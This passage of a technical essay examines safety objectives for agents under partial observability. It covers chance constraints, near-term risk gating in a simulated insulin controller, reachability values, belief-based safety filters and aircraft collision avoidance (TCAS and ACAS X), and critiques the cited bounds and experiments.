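In the plant, maximising whole-run safety makes further leaks more likely. Closing the right pipe leads to a leak with probability 0.60, against 0.40 for the left. The agent still closes the right pipe because 0.48 of the 0.60 comes from runs that already contain a leak, where preventing another doesn't count towards the goal. The worst-case agent, by contrast, closed the left pipe because the accumulated damage might be greatest there.

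The better choice depends on how much harm a repeated leak does. Suppose a first leak does 1 unit of harm and a later one does c units. Closing the left pipe leads to an expected harm of 0.40, and closing the right pipe leads to 0.12 + 0.48c. Closing the right pipe is better only if c is below 7/12, or about 0.58. If the first leak ruins everything that a second could damage, c is zero and the whole-run goal is appropriate. If each leak poisons different people, c is close to 1 and the agent should close the left pipe.

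When c is 1, the goal is to minimise the expected number of leaks, which is a sum, so the ordinary belief is sufficient. For any other value of c, the agent still needs the flag. If the penalty kept changing with each leak, the agent would need a count of past leaks instead.

Writing off failed runs can also lead an agent to fail on purpose when failing saves money or energy. Suppose a drone is allowed to crash on at most 10% of its flights. A successful flight uses 10 units of battery, and a crash at take-off uses none. By deliberately crashing at take-off 10% of the time, the drone can cut its average battery use from 10 units to 9 without breaking the limit. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) shows that the best rule for goals of this kind needs a flag recording whether the run has been safe so far, even when the agent can observe the state, and warns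 that such rules can be "controversial".

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimising the expected cost of safe runs only. The drone would then have no incentive to crash to save battery, because its successful flights use 10 units on average either way. This goal doesn't give the agent a reason to prevent further harm once a run has failed, so a designer who cares about that harm has to include it.

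The table lists a sufficient summary for each goal, assuming that the agent's model is correct.

| Safety goal | Sufficient summary |
|---|---|
| Minimise the expected squared deviation from a target, with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise | The mean of the belief, with the variance calculated in advance |
| Keep the probability of a violation below a limit for one decision | The probability of a violation for each action; with a Gaussian belief, the mean and standard deviation |
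| Keep the probability of a violation below a limit for a whole run, with the state observed | The state and the remaining risk allowance |
| Never cause a violation | The belief support |
| Minimise the worst final cost or the worst cost of any single step | The set of states consistent with the history |
| Minimise the worst total cost | The highest accumulated cost for each possible state; the set of possible states alone if the costs before the last step depend only on the actions |
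| Minimise the expected number of violations | The ordinary full belief |
| Maximise the probability that the whole run is safe | The probability of each state together with "safe so far" |

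## Is the near-term risk of each action enough?

To keep the probability of a violation below a limit for one decision, an agent needs only the probability that each action would cause one. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a controller that applies such a limit at every decision, using risks it learns to predict from recent history. They tested it on simulated insulin dosing and robot navigation.

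They acknowledge that a near-term risk signal "cannot generally encode all information in a full belief state", but argue that it may be enough in practice when most of the danger lies in the near future.

### How the controller chooses an action

At each step, the risk-gated controller does the following:

1. It condenses the last few observations and actions into a short description of the situation.
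2. It predicts the near-term risk of each available action.
3. It estimates each action's long-run reward with several separately trained models, called critics, and notes the highest and lowest estimates.
4. It mixes the two: (1 − risk) × highest estimate + risk × lowest estimate.
5. It rules out every action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit and takes the remaining action with the highest mixed value. If no action remains, it takes the least risky one.

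In the insulin task, the controller makes a decision every three minutes. By default, it uses a window of eight steps, five critics and a risk limit of 0.25. The description contains the current glucose reading, its trend, the previous dose and an estimate of how much earlier insulin is still active. The amount of active insulin is a hidden quantity, so the controller still relies on some state estimation.

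The table shows the calculation for three doses, with made-up numbers.

| Dose | Predicted risk | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Mixed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 6 | 4 | 5.96 |
| Small | 0.20 | 9 | 5 | 8.20 |
| Large | 0.30 | 12 | 4 | 9.60 |

The large dose has the highest mixed value but exceeds the limit, so the controller gives the small one. If the three risks were 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80 instead, the controller would give no insulin.

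The controller learns its risk predictor and its critics together from stored experience. During training, it also reduces each reward by a penalty proportional to the predicted risk.

The mixing step is less cautious than it looks. An action that passes the limit has a risk of at most 0.25, so the highest estimate gets at least three quarters of the weight in its mixed value. Liu and colleagues show that, with many critics, the errors in the highest and lowest estimates approach the largest possible in each direction. If those errors are equally large, the mixed value is too high for any action with a risk below 0.5, which includes every action that passes the limit. The overestimate is smaller for riskier actions, but most of the caution has to come from the limit and the penalty.

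The controller also relies on more than risk. The most rewarding permitted action can't be identified from the risks alone, as in the choice between running a machine at full speed and running it slowly, so the critics estimate it from the recent history. Even if the controller worked perfectly, this wouldn't show that an agent can act on the risks alone.

### How much does a short window lose?

Liu and colleagues compare their controller's values with those of an ideal one that has the whole history and knows the true risks. They give this bound on the difference:

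KCfᵂ ÷ (1 − γ)² + |λ − λ*| ÷ (1 − γ) + λ*e ÷ (1 − γ)

The first term accounts for the history that the window drops. W is the number of steps in the window, γ is the discount factor, and K limits how quickly the reward changes with the state. The second term accounts for using a penalty weight λ instead of the ideal weight λ*. In the third term, e is the error in the predicted risk, which is supposed to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

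The constants C and f come from an assumption that old history is forgotten exponentially, meaning that the belief based on the last W steps is within a total variation distance of Cfᵂ of the belief based on the whole history, where f is less than 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to the same event.

Even with fairly fast forgetting, the first term can be large. If f is 0.8 and γ is 0.95, the multiplier fᵂ ÷ (1 − γ)² is about 67 for a window of 8 steps and 0.05 for one of 40. If C and K are 1 and each reward is between 0 and 1, the bound for 8 steps guarantees nothing, because the total reward can't exceed 20. The multiplier falls below 20 at 14 steps and below 1 at 27 steps, or 81 minutes in the insulin task, where the default window is 24 minutes. These values are only illustrative, because Liu and colleagues don't estimate f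 or C for either task.

A second assumption is that, with enough data, the risk predicted from the window converges to the true risk given the whole history, for every history. This presupposes much of what is in question. Suppose two equally common histories end in the same eight steps, but the next dose has a risk of 0.10 after one and 0.30 after the other. A predictor that receives only those steps must predict the same risk for both. With more data, its prediction will approach the average, 0.20, which is wrong by 0.10 in each case. More data cannot remove this error, so the assumption rules out such pairs of histories.

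Liu and colleagues support this assumption with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. But the true average here is taken over histories with the same window, so the risk for any one history can differ from it. Exponential forgetting limits this difference to Cfᵂ, which is 0.17 for eight steps with the figures above. An action with a windowed risk of 0.25 could therefore have a true risk of up to 0.42.

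Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, derive forgetting from conditions on the model instead of assuming it. They require each state to follow any other in one step with probability at least α, and each observation to have probability at least β in every state. With S states, each step then multiplies the distance between any two beliefs by at most 1 − Sαβ.

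Their bound on the loss also has a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − γ)², but the part due to estimation has a floor that more data can't lower. A longer window can lower it, but requires far more data, because the number of steps needed grows with A²ᵂ, where A is the number of actions and W is the window length. With two actions and a 40-step window, this factor alone is 2⁸⁰, or more than 10²⁴.

These conditions are hard to meet. For instance, glucose can't move from any level to any other in three minutes. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that a weaker condition covering several steps would also work. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the influence of the past may still fade in a task that fails them. But Jordan and Kamgarpour say that guarantees for finite windows seem "hopeless" without some form of this forgetting. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) also relies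 on forgetting to show that learning from a finite window can be nearly optimal.

### Is the bound correct?

Liu and colleagues' proof sketch has a gap in its first estimate, which compares the expected reward under two beliefs. They multiply the total variation distance by K, the most that the reward can change per unit of change in the state. But total variation measures only how much probability is misplaced, not how far.

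Suppose one belief assigns probability 1 to a glucose level of 100 mg/dL, while another assigns 0.99 to 100 mg/dL and 0.01 to 40 mg/dL. The distance between them is 0.01. If the reward falls by 1 for every mg/dL below 100, the expected rewards differ by 0.6, but the formula allows a difference of only 0.01.

The missing factor is the diameter, the largest distance between two possible states. K goes with the Kantorovich distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) states that, on a bounded space, this distance is at most the total variation distance multiplied by the diameter. In the example, the diameter is at least 60, enough to cover the difference.

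This gap can be closed if the possible values are bounded, as Liu and colleagues assume for glucose readings. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, point out that bounds containing the diameter are useless when the values are unbounded. If the readings could span 360 mg/dL, the first term would be 360 times larger, and with f at 0.8, offsetting this would take 27 more steps of history. A better repair is to replace K with the range of possible rewards, which leaves the figures of 67 and 0.05 unchanged when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs*, describe earlier bounds of this type, which multiply total variation by the largest possible cost.

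Two other steps are harder to repair. The first is the assumption that the value of the best permitted action changes smoothly with the belief, since a hard limit can make it jump. If the only rewarding action has a risk of 0.249, the agent is allowed to take it. If the agent estimates that risk as 0.251, the action is forbidden, so the agent can lose the entire reward through an error of 0.002.

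The other problem is that the two controllers have different rewards. The ideal controller only has to avoid actions whose risk is above the limit. The learning rule in the proof also adds λ × (limit − risk) to the reward. If λ and λ* are both 4, the limit is 0.25 and an action's risk is 0.05, this adds 0.8 at that step. The controllers' values would differ even with unlimited history and perfect risk estimates, when the bound implies they should be equal. The bound is therefore a useful list of possible errors, but not a reliable guarantee.

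Liu and colleagues also state that, with high probability, their controller agrees with a "POMDP" policy whenever that policy is safe by a sufficient margin. This policy takes the action with the highest value according to the same windowed estimates, without the risk limit. The name is misleading because the policy doesn't use a belief. The result means only that adding a limit doesn't change a choice that already meets it.

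### Simulated insulin dosing

Liu and colleagues ran their first experiment in the UVa/Padova simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes. They trained the controller on each virtual patient for 30 simulated days, then evaluated it for 14 days. The patients ate four meals a day at roughly fixed times, and the controller couldn't observe how much of each meal was still unabsorbed. The table gives average results from 10 virtual patients. "In range" means a glucose level between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

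| Controller | Adults: in range | Adults: below 70 | Adults: above 180 | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: below 70 | Adolescents: above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 66.6% | 20.3% | 13.1% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 20.5% | 65.7% | 13.8% | 20.5% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 22.1% | 66.3% | 13.3% | 20.4% |
| Belief-based planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 56.9% | 10.0% | 33.1% |
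| Risk-gated controller | 82.0% | 4.2% | 13.8% | 71.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% |

PID is a traditional control rule that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. PPO is a general reinforcement learning method, and Safe-PPO is a version designed for safer glucose control.

The risk-gated controller kept glucose in range for longer than any other controller in both age groups. In adults, it beat the belief-based planner by 7.6 percentage points, but the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 12.0 and 16.5 points. PID came within 1.6 points of the risk-gated controller.

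Liu and colleagues' controller was not the best at preventing low glucose, the violation that the theory is about. Adults spent 4.2% of the time below 70 mg/dL with it and 1.9% with Safe-PPO, or about 14 hours compared with 6 over 14 days. Safe-PPO did this partly by letting glucose run high more often, so which controller is safer depends on how harmful low glucose is compared with high glucose. Liu and colleagues combine the three measures by averaging each controller's ranks, and their controller comes first in both groups. But this average gives low and high glucose equal weight, and PID comes second in both groups even though adults spent 9.7% of the time below 70 mg/dL with it.

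The risk-gated controller was also much faster than the planner. Its total runtime for adults was 144 seconds, compared with 1,351 for the planner, and it took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62. Decisions are three minutes apart, so either is fast enough on the laptop used for the tests. The difference could matter on a small battery-powered device, or in a task that requires many decisions per second.

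The system had safeguards besides the learned risk. A rule-based teacher chose the doses early in training, and separate hard-coded rules blocked insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling. The learned risk did affect safety, since raising the risk limit could substantially increase the time glucose spent below 70 mg/dL. Liu and colleagues also varied the window, the number of critics and the penalty, but they don't report a test without the hard-coded rules, so it is less clear how much the learned risk added to those rules.

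Performance changed little when the window length was close to the default. This is some evidence that slightly older readings added little in this simulator. But the estimate of active insulin may already have included the most useful information about earlier doses, and regular meals may have made the past less important than it would be for a real patient.

### Did the controller predict risk accurately?

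Liu and colleagues compared the predicted risks with risks calculated afterwards from the next glucose reading. The two matched very closely, with a correlation of 0.998 and an average absolute error of 0.0055. However, they calculated both with the controller's own risk formula, replacing only the predicted change in glucose with the actual one. They say that this is not a test against an independent clinical standard. If the formula gave too little weight to some danger, both figures would be wrong in the same way. Glucose also tends to change little in three minutes, which probably makes the next reading easy to predict.

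The comparison covers the last 48 hours of evaluation, or 960 decisions if it follows a single patient. The predicted risk was above the limit of 0.25 in 47.60% of steps, and the later figure was above it in 49.27%. The two were on the same side of the limit in 98.12% of steps, which corresponds to 18 disagreements in 960 decisions. Of these, 17 were in the dangerous direction, with the prediction within the limit and the later figure above it.

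The predicted risk was also above the limit in almost half of the steps. If these predictions are for the doses that the controller actually gave, no dose met the limit in those steps, and the controller was relying on its fallback. The theoretical guarantee that the controller will replace an unsafe action with a safe enough one assumes that some action always meets the limit.

The predicted risk also doesn't seem to be a probability of low glucose. If it were the probability that the next reading would be below 70, we would expect 457 predictions above 0.25 to produce at least 114 low readings in two days, or about 12% of the time. Over the full evaluation, glucose was low an average of 4.2% of the time for adults and 11.2% for adolescents. Liu and colleagues describe the prediction as an estimate of the "likelihood or severity" of entering an unsafe region, so a limit of 0.25 doesn't necessarily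 mean a one in four chance of harm.

A more informative test would compare the predicted and actual rates of low glucose after each size of dose. An average over all steps could hide overconfidence about large doses if the controller rarely gave them. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* develops safety guarantees that hold separately for each action taken, as a limit on individual actions requires.

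### Robot navigation

The second experiment used two tasks from Safety-Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot earns rewards for completing a task and incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. In PointGoal it has to reach a series of targets, and in PointCircle it has to move in a circle.

| Controller | PointGoal: reward | PointGoal: cost | PointGoal: reward per cost | PointCircle: reward | PointCircle: cost | PointCircle: reward per cost |
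|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.37 | 109.87 | 0.103 | 25.15 | 278.48 | 0.090 |
| PCPO | −0.73 | 5.67 | −0.129 | 3.13 | 51.65 | 0.061 |
| Belief-based planner | −0.71 | 101.50 | −0.007 | 9.53 | 237.23 | 0.040 |
| Risk-gated controller | 5.39 | 36.93 | 0.146 | 10.86 | 106.47 | 0.102 |

The risk-gated controller had the highest reward per unit of cost in both tasks, but two of the other ten methods had lower costs in PointGoal, and five did in PointCircle. PCPO, which is designed to satisfy a cost constraint, had the lowest cost in both tasks but earned little or no reward.

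Reward per cost is a poor measure of safety because it sets no limit on harm. A robot with five times the reward and five times the cost of the risk-gated controller would get the same score. Liu and colleagues also report each cost divided by 25, a cost limit that Safety-Gym studies often use. Their controller's cost was about 1.5 times that limit in PointGoal and 4.3 times in PointCircle.

Some of the comparisons look weak. In PointGoal, two methods designed to control costs, TRPO-Lag and FOCOPS, had average costs of 195 and 309, well above that of PPO, which doesn't constrain costs. They may have been poorly tuned or not trained for long enough. In both tasks, TRPO-Lag also has exactly the same average and standard deviation as another method, RCPO, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. The averages are based on only three random seeds.

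### What does beating a belief-based planner show?

The full belief is sufficient for maximising expected rewards, so an exact planner with a correct model and the same objective would have done at least as well, on average, as any rule based on a short window. The planner's poor results could therefore be due to an inaccurate model, a crude approximation of the belief, too short a planning horizon, a different objective or chance, but not to a lack of information in the true belief.

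Liu and colleagues don't give enough detail about the planner to tell these explanations apart. They label it "POMDP" and cite a 1998 survey of applications, but don't specify its patient model, how it represented beliefs, how far ahead it planned, or whether it had the same hard-coded insulin rules as their own controller. In PointGoal, the planner earned a negative reward and had nearly three times the risk-gated controller's cost, so it wasn't a strong example of what belief-based control can do.

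Other belief-based methods work quite differently. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs et al., 2026) develops a safety controller that operates on beliefs without relying on a single tree search, which many planners use to explore possible futures step by step. Losing to one planner is weak evidence of how such a method would perform.

Li and Shen separate information gaps from other losses, which helps to explain the result. A belief-based planner can have no information gap and still perform badly because its model or calculations are poor. A controller that uses recent history may lack some relevant information but make better use of what it has. The experiments compare only total loss, so they don't measure how much the missing information matters. They do support the practical claim that a learned risk estimate can be a good choice when the available planner is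 slow or inaccurate.

To measure that, researchers could change only the source of the risk estimate and keep the critics, risk limit, fallback and hard-coded rules the same. One version would predict risk from the last 24 minutes of data. The other would calculate it from a belief about unabsorbed food and active insulin, using the simulator's own equations. The simulated patients should eat at irregular times and sometimes have a large, slowly absorbed meal, so that what they ate an hour ago still affects the risk of the next dose.

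## What does a near-term risk estimate leave out?

Even an exact near-term risk covers only harm that could occur within its time limit. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², and an obstacle blocks the whole road 35 m ahead. The car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. Its risk over the next second is zero whatever the driver does, because it can travel only 20 m in that time. But a collision is already certain, because even with full braking the car hits the obstacle after about 2.6 seconds, at about 7 m/s.

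### Points of no return

A controller that braked only when a collision was less than a second away would start braking 20 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 14 m/s. To avoid the collision, the controller would have to brake at least 40 m away, when the risk of a collision within the next second was still zero.

A longer time limit helps only partly. Four seconds would be enough at this speed, because the car takes four seconds to stop, but the risk over those four seconds depends on what the driver does. If the estimate assumes a constant speed, it counts every obstacle within 80 m as a collision, including those the driver could still avoid by braking later. If the estimate comes from past driving, it depends on how promptly those drivers braked. The risk limit in Liu and colleagues' insulin controller similarly misses later harm, because it covers only the next three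 minutes and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The controller's long-run reward estimates may reflect some of that harm.

Reachability analysis avoids the problem by assuming the best possible response from now on. It starts with a safety margin g, which is negative when the system has failed. For the car, g is the distance to the obstacle. The reachability value V is the smallest margin that will occur if the driver responds as well as possible:

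V = distance − speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 35 − 40 = −5 m

The margin is still 35 m, but the value is −5 m because the car is 5 m short of the distance it needs. A state is past the point of no return when its margin is positive but its value is negative.

For more complicated systems, a computer can work out the value from this equation:

V(state) = the smaller of g(state) and the highest V(next state) that any action can achieve

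The smallest margin occurs either now or later, and the agent can influence only what happens later. If another driver or a pedestrian is involved, the calculation can use the worst actions they could take. A safety filter can then allow any action that keeps the value at zero or above, and otherwise take the best response. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the car's value is 10 m, so the filter would let the driver continue for half a second before braking fully.

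A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the states the system must stay within, and the filter limits how quickly h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how early the filter intervenes. If h is the car's reachability value and α is 1 per second, the car must brake at 5 × (1 − h ÷ speed) m/s² or more. At 20 m/s, the car need not brake at 60 m, but it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 50 m and fully at 40 m. Of the actions that meet this condition, the filter usually picks the one closest to the proposed action.

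### Why the value has to depend on the belief

Suppose the road may be wet, in which case the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s² and needs 80 m to stop. With an obstacle 60 m ahead, the value is 20 m if the road is dry and −20 m if it is wet. If the road has a one in ten chance of being wet, there is the same chance that a collision is already unavoidable, yet the average value is 16 m, which looks safe.

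The agent could instead calculate the probability that the value is negative, but this can also mislead. Suppose the car can't stop in time but can swerve left or right, and fog hides which side a fallen tree is blocking. Whichever side is blocked, the other is safe, so the probability of a negative value is zero. But the driver has to choose without knowing where the tree is, and if it is equally likely to be on either side, the chance of a collision is one half. If the fog will clear before the driver has to swerve, the car is safe from the same position.

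The value must therefore depend on what the agent believes and on what it will learn before it has to act. The agent can calculate it from a full belief or from a smaller information state. If the goal is never to fail, the belief support (the set of states with nonzero probability) is enough.

In *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2020), Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues apply these ideas directly to beliefs. They define safety as keeping the total probability of the unsafe states at or below a limit at every step. Each action and observation changes the belief, so they treat it as the state of a system whose dynamics depend on the action. If a function of the belief, called a "barrier certificate", satisfies a set of inequalities, then the probability of the unsafe states can never exceed the limit. This method avoids solving the POMDP, which is undecidable in general. But a limit at every step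 doesn't cap the risk of a whole run, because small risks can add up.

### The value of observing first

A near-term risk estimate also leaves out what the agent could learn by waiting. Suppose the agent can inspect the machine before running it, and the inspection shows whether the machine is hot but doesn't distinguish cool from warm. As before, the benefit of running is 6 and the penalty for a violation is 100.

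| | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of running without an inspection | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Probability that the inspection shows "hot" | 0.05 | 0 |
| Risk of running after a "not hot" result | 0.026 | 0.055 |
| Overall risk of inspecting, then running unless hot | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| Expected value of running at once | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of inspecting first | 3.2 | 0.5 |

If an inspection costs 1, the agent should inspect under belief A but not under belief B. With a risk limit of 0.04, the agent is not allowed to run the machine immediately under either belief, but under belief A an inspection would make running it permissible 95% of the time. The risk estimate of 0.055 does not capture this difference.

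Inspecting lowers the overall risk only because the agent then vents a hot machine instead of running it. Under belief A, the risk of running rises to 0.6 if the inspection shows "hot" and falls to 0.026 if it doesn't, but the average is still 0.055. A filter that assumes the belief will stay the same therefore assigns no benefit to inspecting.

The agent could store the risk with an inspection alongside the risk without one, but in this example the two figures determine the whole belief. The 0.025 comes entirely from the warm state, so the machine is warm with probability 0.25. The remaining 0.03 comes from the hot state, so the machine is hot with probability 0.05.

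### A filter that counts on future learning

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) adds a way to certify a safety filter that Hu and four colleagues introduced in 2023. The filter includes future learning in the reachability value.

In the simulated test, an autonomous car meets a person crossing the road. The car observes the person's position but doesn't know whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, or which of nine points along the roadside they are heading for. It keeps a probability for each possibility and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person moves. The filter's input has 18 numbers, seven for the physical positions and motion and 11 for the belief. Exact reachability calculations on a grid aren't practical beyond about seven dimensions, so a neural network approximates the value.

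At each step, the calculation assumes that the person will take the worst action that fits any sufficiently probable hypothesis. For the choice between pedestrian and Segway rider, the probability threshold is 0.2. The calculation also predicts how the belief will change, so the car doesn't have to slow down now for a possibility that it will be able to rule out in time.

This threshold has the same weakness as an outright belief. The filter can ignore a 19% chance that the person is on a Segway, no matter how serious the mistake would be.

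Hu ran 1,000 randomised trials against an opponent trained to cause failures. With the belief-based filter, the car avoided collisions and stayed on the road in 94.3% of trials, and completed its task within ten seconds in 99.8%. With a filter trained the same way on the physical state alone, those rates were 77.7% and 37.6%.

The low completion rate is expected from an overly cautious filter. The low safety rate is more surprising, because an exact filter that prepares for more possibilities should be at least as safe whenever a safe response exists. Few positions may be safe against every action the person might take, or the neural network may have approximated the value badly, but the trials don't distinguish these explanations.

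The opponent also learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car's belief split almost evenly between the hypotheses. This delayed the learning that the filter relied on.

An exact version of the filter would guarantee safety if the person's action always fell within the range the car considered possible. To test the approximate version, Hu simulated 20,000 encounters from starting points that the filter rated as safe with a small margin, and 438 ended in failure. Hu then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns results from a sample into a guarantee about new cases from the same distribution, to certify a safety rate of at least 97.34%, with a one in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong.

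Most failures followed a mistaken inference. In 475 encounters, the person did something outside the range the car considered possible, and 338 of these (71%) ended in failure. The failure rate in the other encounters was about 0.5%.

Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict where the inference would go wrong, and it rejected 4.67% of starting points. Of 20,000 encounters that began at the remaining points, 107 failed, which raised the certified rate to 99.21%. This figure doesn't cover the rejected cases, in which the car would have to return control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter. Both certificates apply only to encounters like those in the simulation, with the same opponent.

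### A separate controller for gathering information

Vahs and colleagues instead give safety and information gathering to separate controllers. Their robot represents its belief with a particle filter, a large collection of sample states called particles. At each moment, the robot chooses its action in three stages:

1. A reference controller proposes moving the average of the particles towards the goal.
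2. If the robot is too unsure of its position, an information-gathering controller changes this proposal as little as it can while still expecting to make progress towards reducing the uncertainty. It learns what counts as progress through reinforcement learning in simulation.
3. A safety filter, which the researchers call a belief control barrier function, makes the smallest further change that keeps enough of the particles safe.

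With 1,000 particles and a required probability of 0.99, the filter ranks the particles by their smallest safety margin since the last measurement, selects the top 991, and looks for an action that meets the barrier condition for all of them. A particle that entered the unsafe region and left again therefore still counts as unsafe, much as it would with a "safe so far" flag.

In the "lightdark" test, the robot starts somewhere on a line between −10 and 10 and has to come within 1 of the centre. Positions from 10 onwards are unsafe, but the position readings are most accurate at the edge of this region. In the "antenna" test, the robot moves in two dimensions and measures its distance from an antenna. In both tests, it has to move away from the goal to learn where it is. The table gives results from 100 simulations of each test. "Success" means reaching the goal and staying safe throughout.

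| Controller | Lightdark: reached goal | Lightdark: stayed safe | Lightdark: success | Antenna: reached goal | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 51% | 100% | 51% | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Reference and safety filter | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Reference and information gathering | 100% | 3% | 3% | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| All three | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 95% |
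| Tree-search planner (CPFT-DPW, short steps) | 66% | 79% | 56% | 0% | 99% | 0% |

In the antenna test, the safety filter without information gathering kept the robot safe but rarely let it reach the goal, because its position stayed too uncertain for it to find a safe route. Information gathering without the filter led the robot into the unsafe region in 97% of the lightdark runs. Every version had a belief, so the results differed because of how each version used it.

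The comparison with the tree-search planner is less informative because the planner maximised expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost, a goal the table does not measure. Making its time steps ten times shorter raised its safety rate in the lightdark test from 35% to 79%, but lowered the share of runs that reached the goal from 90% to 66%. This fits the researchers' argument that safety requires quick reactions while information gathering requires planning further ahead.

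In these simulations, the robot sets its velocity directly and can stop at once, so it doesn't have the car's problem of stopping too late. The method also ran in real time on a floating platform that has momentum, with 8,000 particles and 50 safety checks per second, but these demonstrations didn't measure a failure rate.

In a third simulation, postponing observations made a robot less safe. The robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, and a setting controlled how quickly it had to reduce its uncertainty. Relaxing this setting from 2 to 0.4 shortened the average successful path from 7.2 to 4.2 m but lowered the share of safe runs from 97% to 88%.

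The formal guarantee is much weaker than the observed results because it applies separately to each interval between measurements. A 0.99 probability of staying safe in each interval guarantees only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, over 50 intervals. In the wall-bumping test, the researchers had to lower the requirement to 0.9 because the robot otherwise wouldn't move. Over a ten-second run with five measurements per second, that guarantees only about a 0.5% chance of staying safe.

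The guarantee also assumes that some action always meets the conditions and that a measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. The second assumption can fail if a measurement makes it likely that the robot is in one of the states the filter set aside. Vahs and colleagues say they didn't observe this in their tests.

### Time to closest approach in aircraft

Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have had decades to find out what a simple summary misses. Katz and colleagues (2025) include the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) and its successor, ACAS X, among the systems regulators have accepted. By 2007, TCAS was on more than 25,000 aircraft and had prevented several catastrophic accidents, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007).

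TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to track their distance, altitude and direction. It decides when to alert the pilots mainly from "tau", an estimate of the time until the aircraft are closest:

tau = distance ÷ closing speed

A similar calculation gives the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS warns the pilots about another aircraft when both times fall below 40 seconds, and tells them how to climb or descend when both fall below 25 seconds. Like the car's stopping distance, these thresholds are meant to leave enough time to respond.

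But tau doesn't distinguish a distant aircraft approaching quickly from a nearby one approaching slowly. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 10 knots have a tau of 180 seconds, far above either threshold. If they are flying almost side by side at 250 knots and one turns 30 degrees towards the other, the closing speed rises to about 125 knots and tau falls to about 14 seconds.

The designers therefore added a distance correction called DMOD, which is 0.55 nautical miles for climb and descend instructions at these altitudes. The modified formula is:

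modified tau = (distance − DMOD² ÷ distance) ÷ closing speed

At five nautical miles, the correction changes tau by only about 1%. At one nautical mile and a closing speed of 10 knots, it reduces tau from 360 to 251 seconds. At 0.55 nautical miles, it reduces tau to zero, so two aircraft half a nautical mile apart meet the horizontal condition for an instruction however slowly they are closing. TCAS has a similar fixed threshold for altitude.

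The correction introduced its own errors. Kuchar (2006) describes an analysis by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which found that modified tau could underestimate the time to a collision by more than 20 seconds in some slow encounters. As a result, TCAS could give an instruction at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. According to slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS also estimates how far apart the aircraft will pass horizontally and gives no instruction if that distance is large enough.

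### What ACAS X estimates instead

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that noisy sensors leave the aircraft's positions and velocities uncertain, and that pilots' behaviour is hard to predict. TCAS projects the aircraft's current motion forward in a straight line, while ACAS X uses a probabilistic model of how both aircraft may move and how the pilot may respond.

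ACAS X's designers calculate the expected penalty for each possible instruction in advance, working backwards from the end of an encounter. A collision has a very large penalty, and unnecessary or disruptive instructions have smaller ones. The expected penalty for waiting accounts for the instructions that ACAS X could still give later, which a near-term risk estimate leaves out.

During a flight, ACAS X "estimates the relative position and speed" of nearby aircraft, according to the computing centre MGHPCC, and compares the costs of the pilot's possible actions. It represents its uncertainty about the encounter with a compact belief, a weighted set of possible states, and averages the costs over those states.

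Averaging costs in this way assumes the state will become known after the next step, which is the mistake in the fog example. It can therefore make waiting look better than it is. The mistake probably matters less for aircraft. New measurements arrive about once a second whatever the pilot does, so the pilot rarely needs to manoeuvre just to find out where the other aircraft is.

The redesign also had practical reasons. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) say in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* that TCAS has substantially reduced the risk of mid-air collisions, but that its rules for choosing instructions are hard to modify and don't easily support new surveillance inputs. They say ACAS X addresses many of TCAS's design limitations.

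According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, a European evaluation confirmed the technical feasibility and operational benefits of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, but with reservations because of the operational performance results.

Even comparing ACAS X directly with TCAS wouldn't show how much the belief contributes, because the two systems also model motion differently and have been tuned for different lengths of time. To find out, researchers could give ACAS X only its single best estimate of each aircraft's position and velocity, keep the same cost tables, and repeat the encounters.

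## What happens when a learned representation omits the hazard?

The designers of ACAS X chose the quantities it tracks, such as the relative positions and speeds of the aircraft. Many newer robots instead learn a representation from camera images, and nobody specifies what it has to contain. If the representation omits whatever makes an action dangerous, a safety filter that relies on it can't account for that danger.

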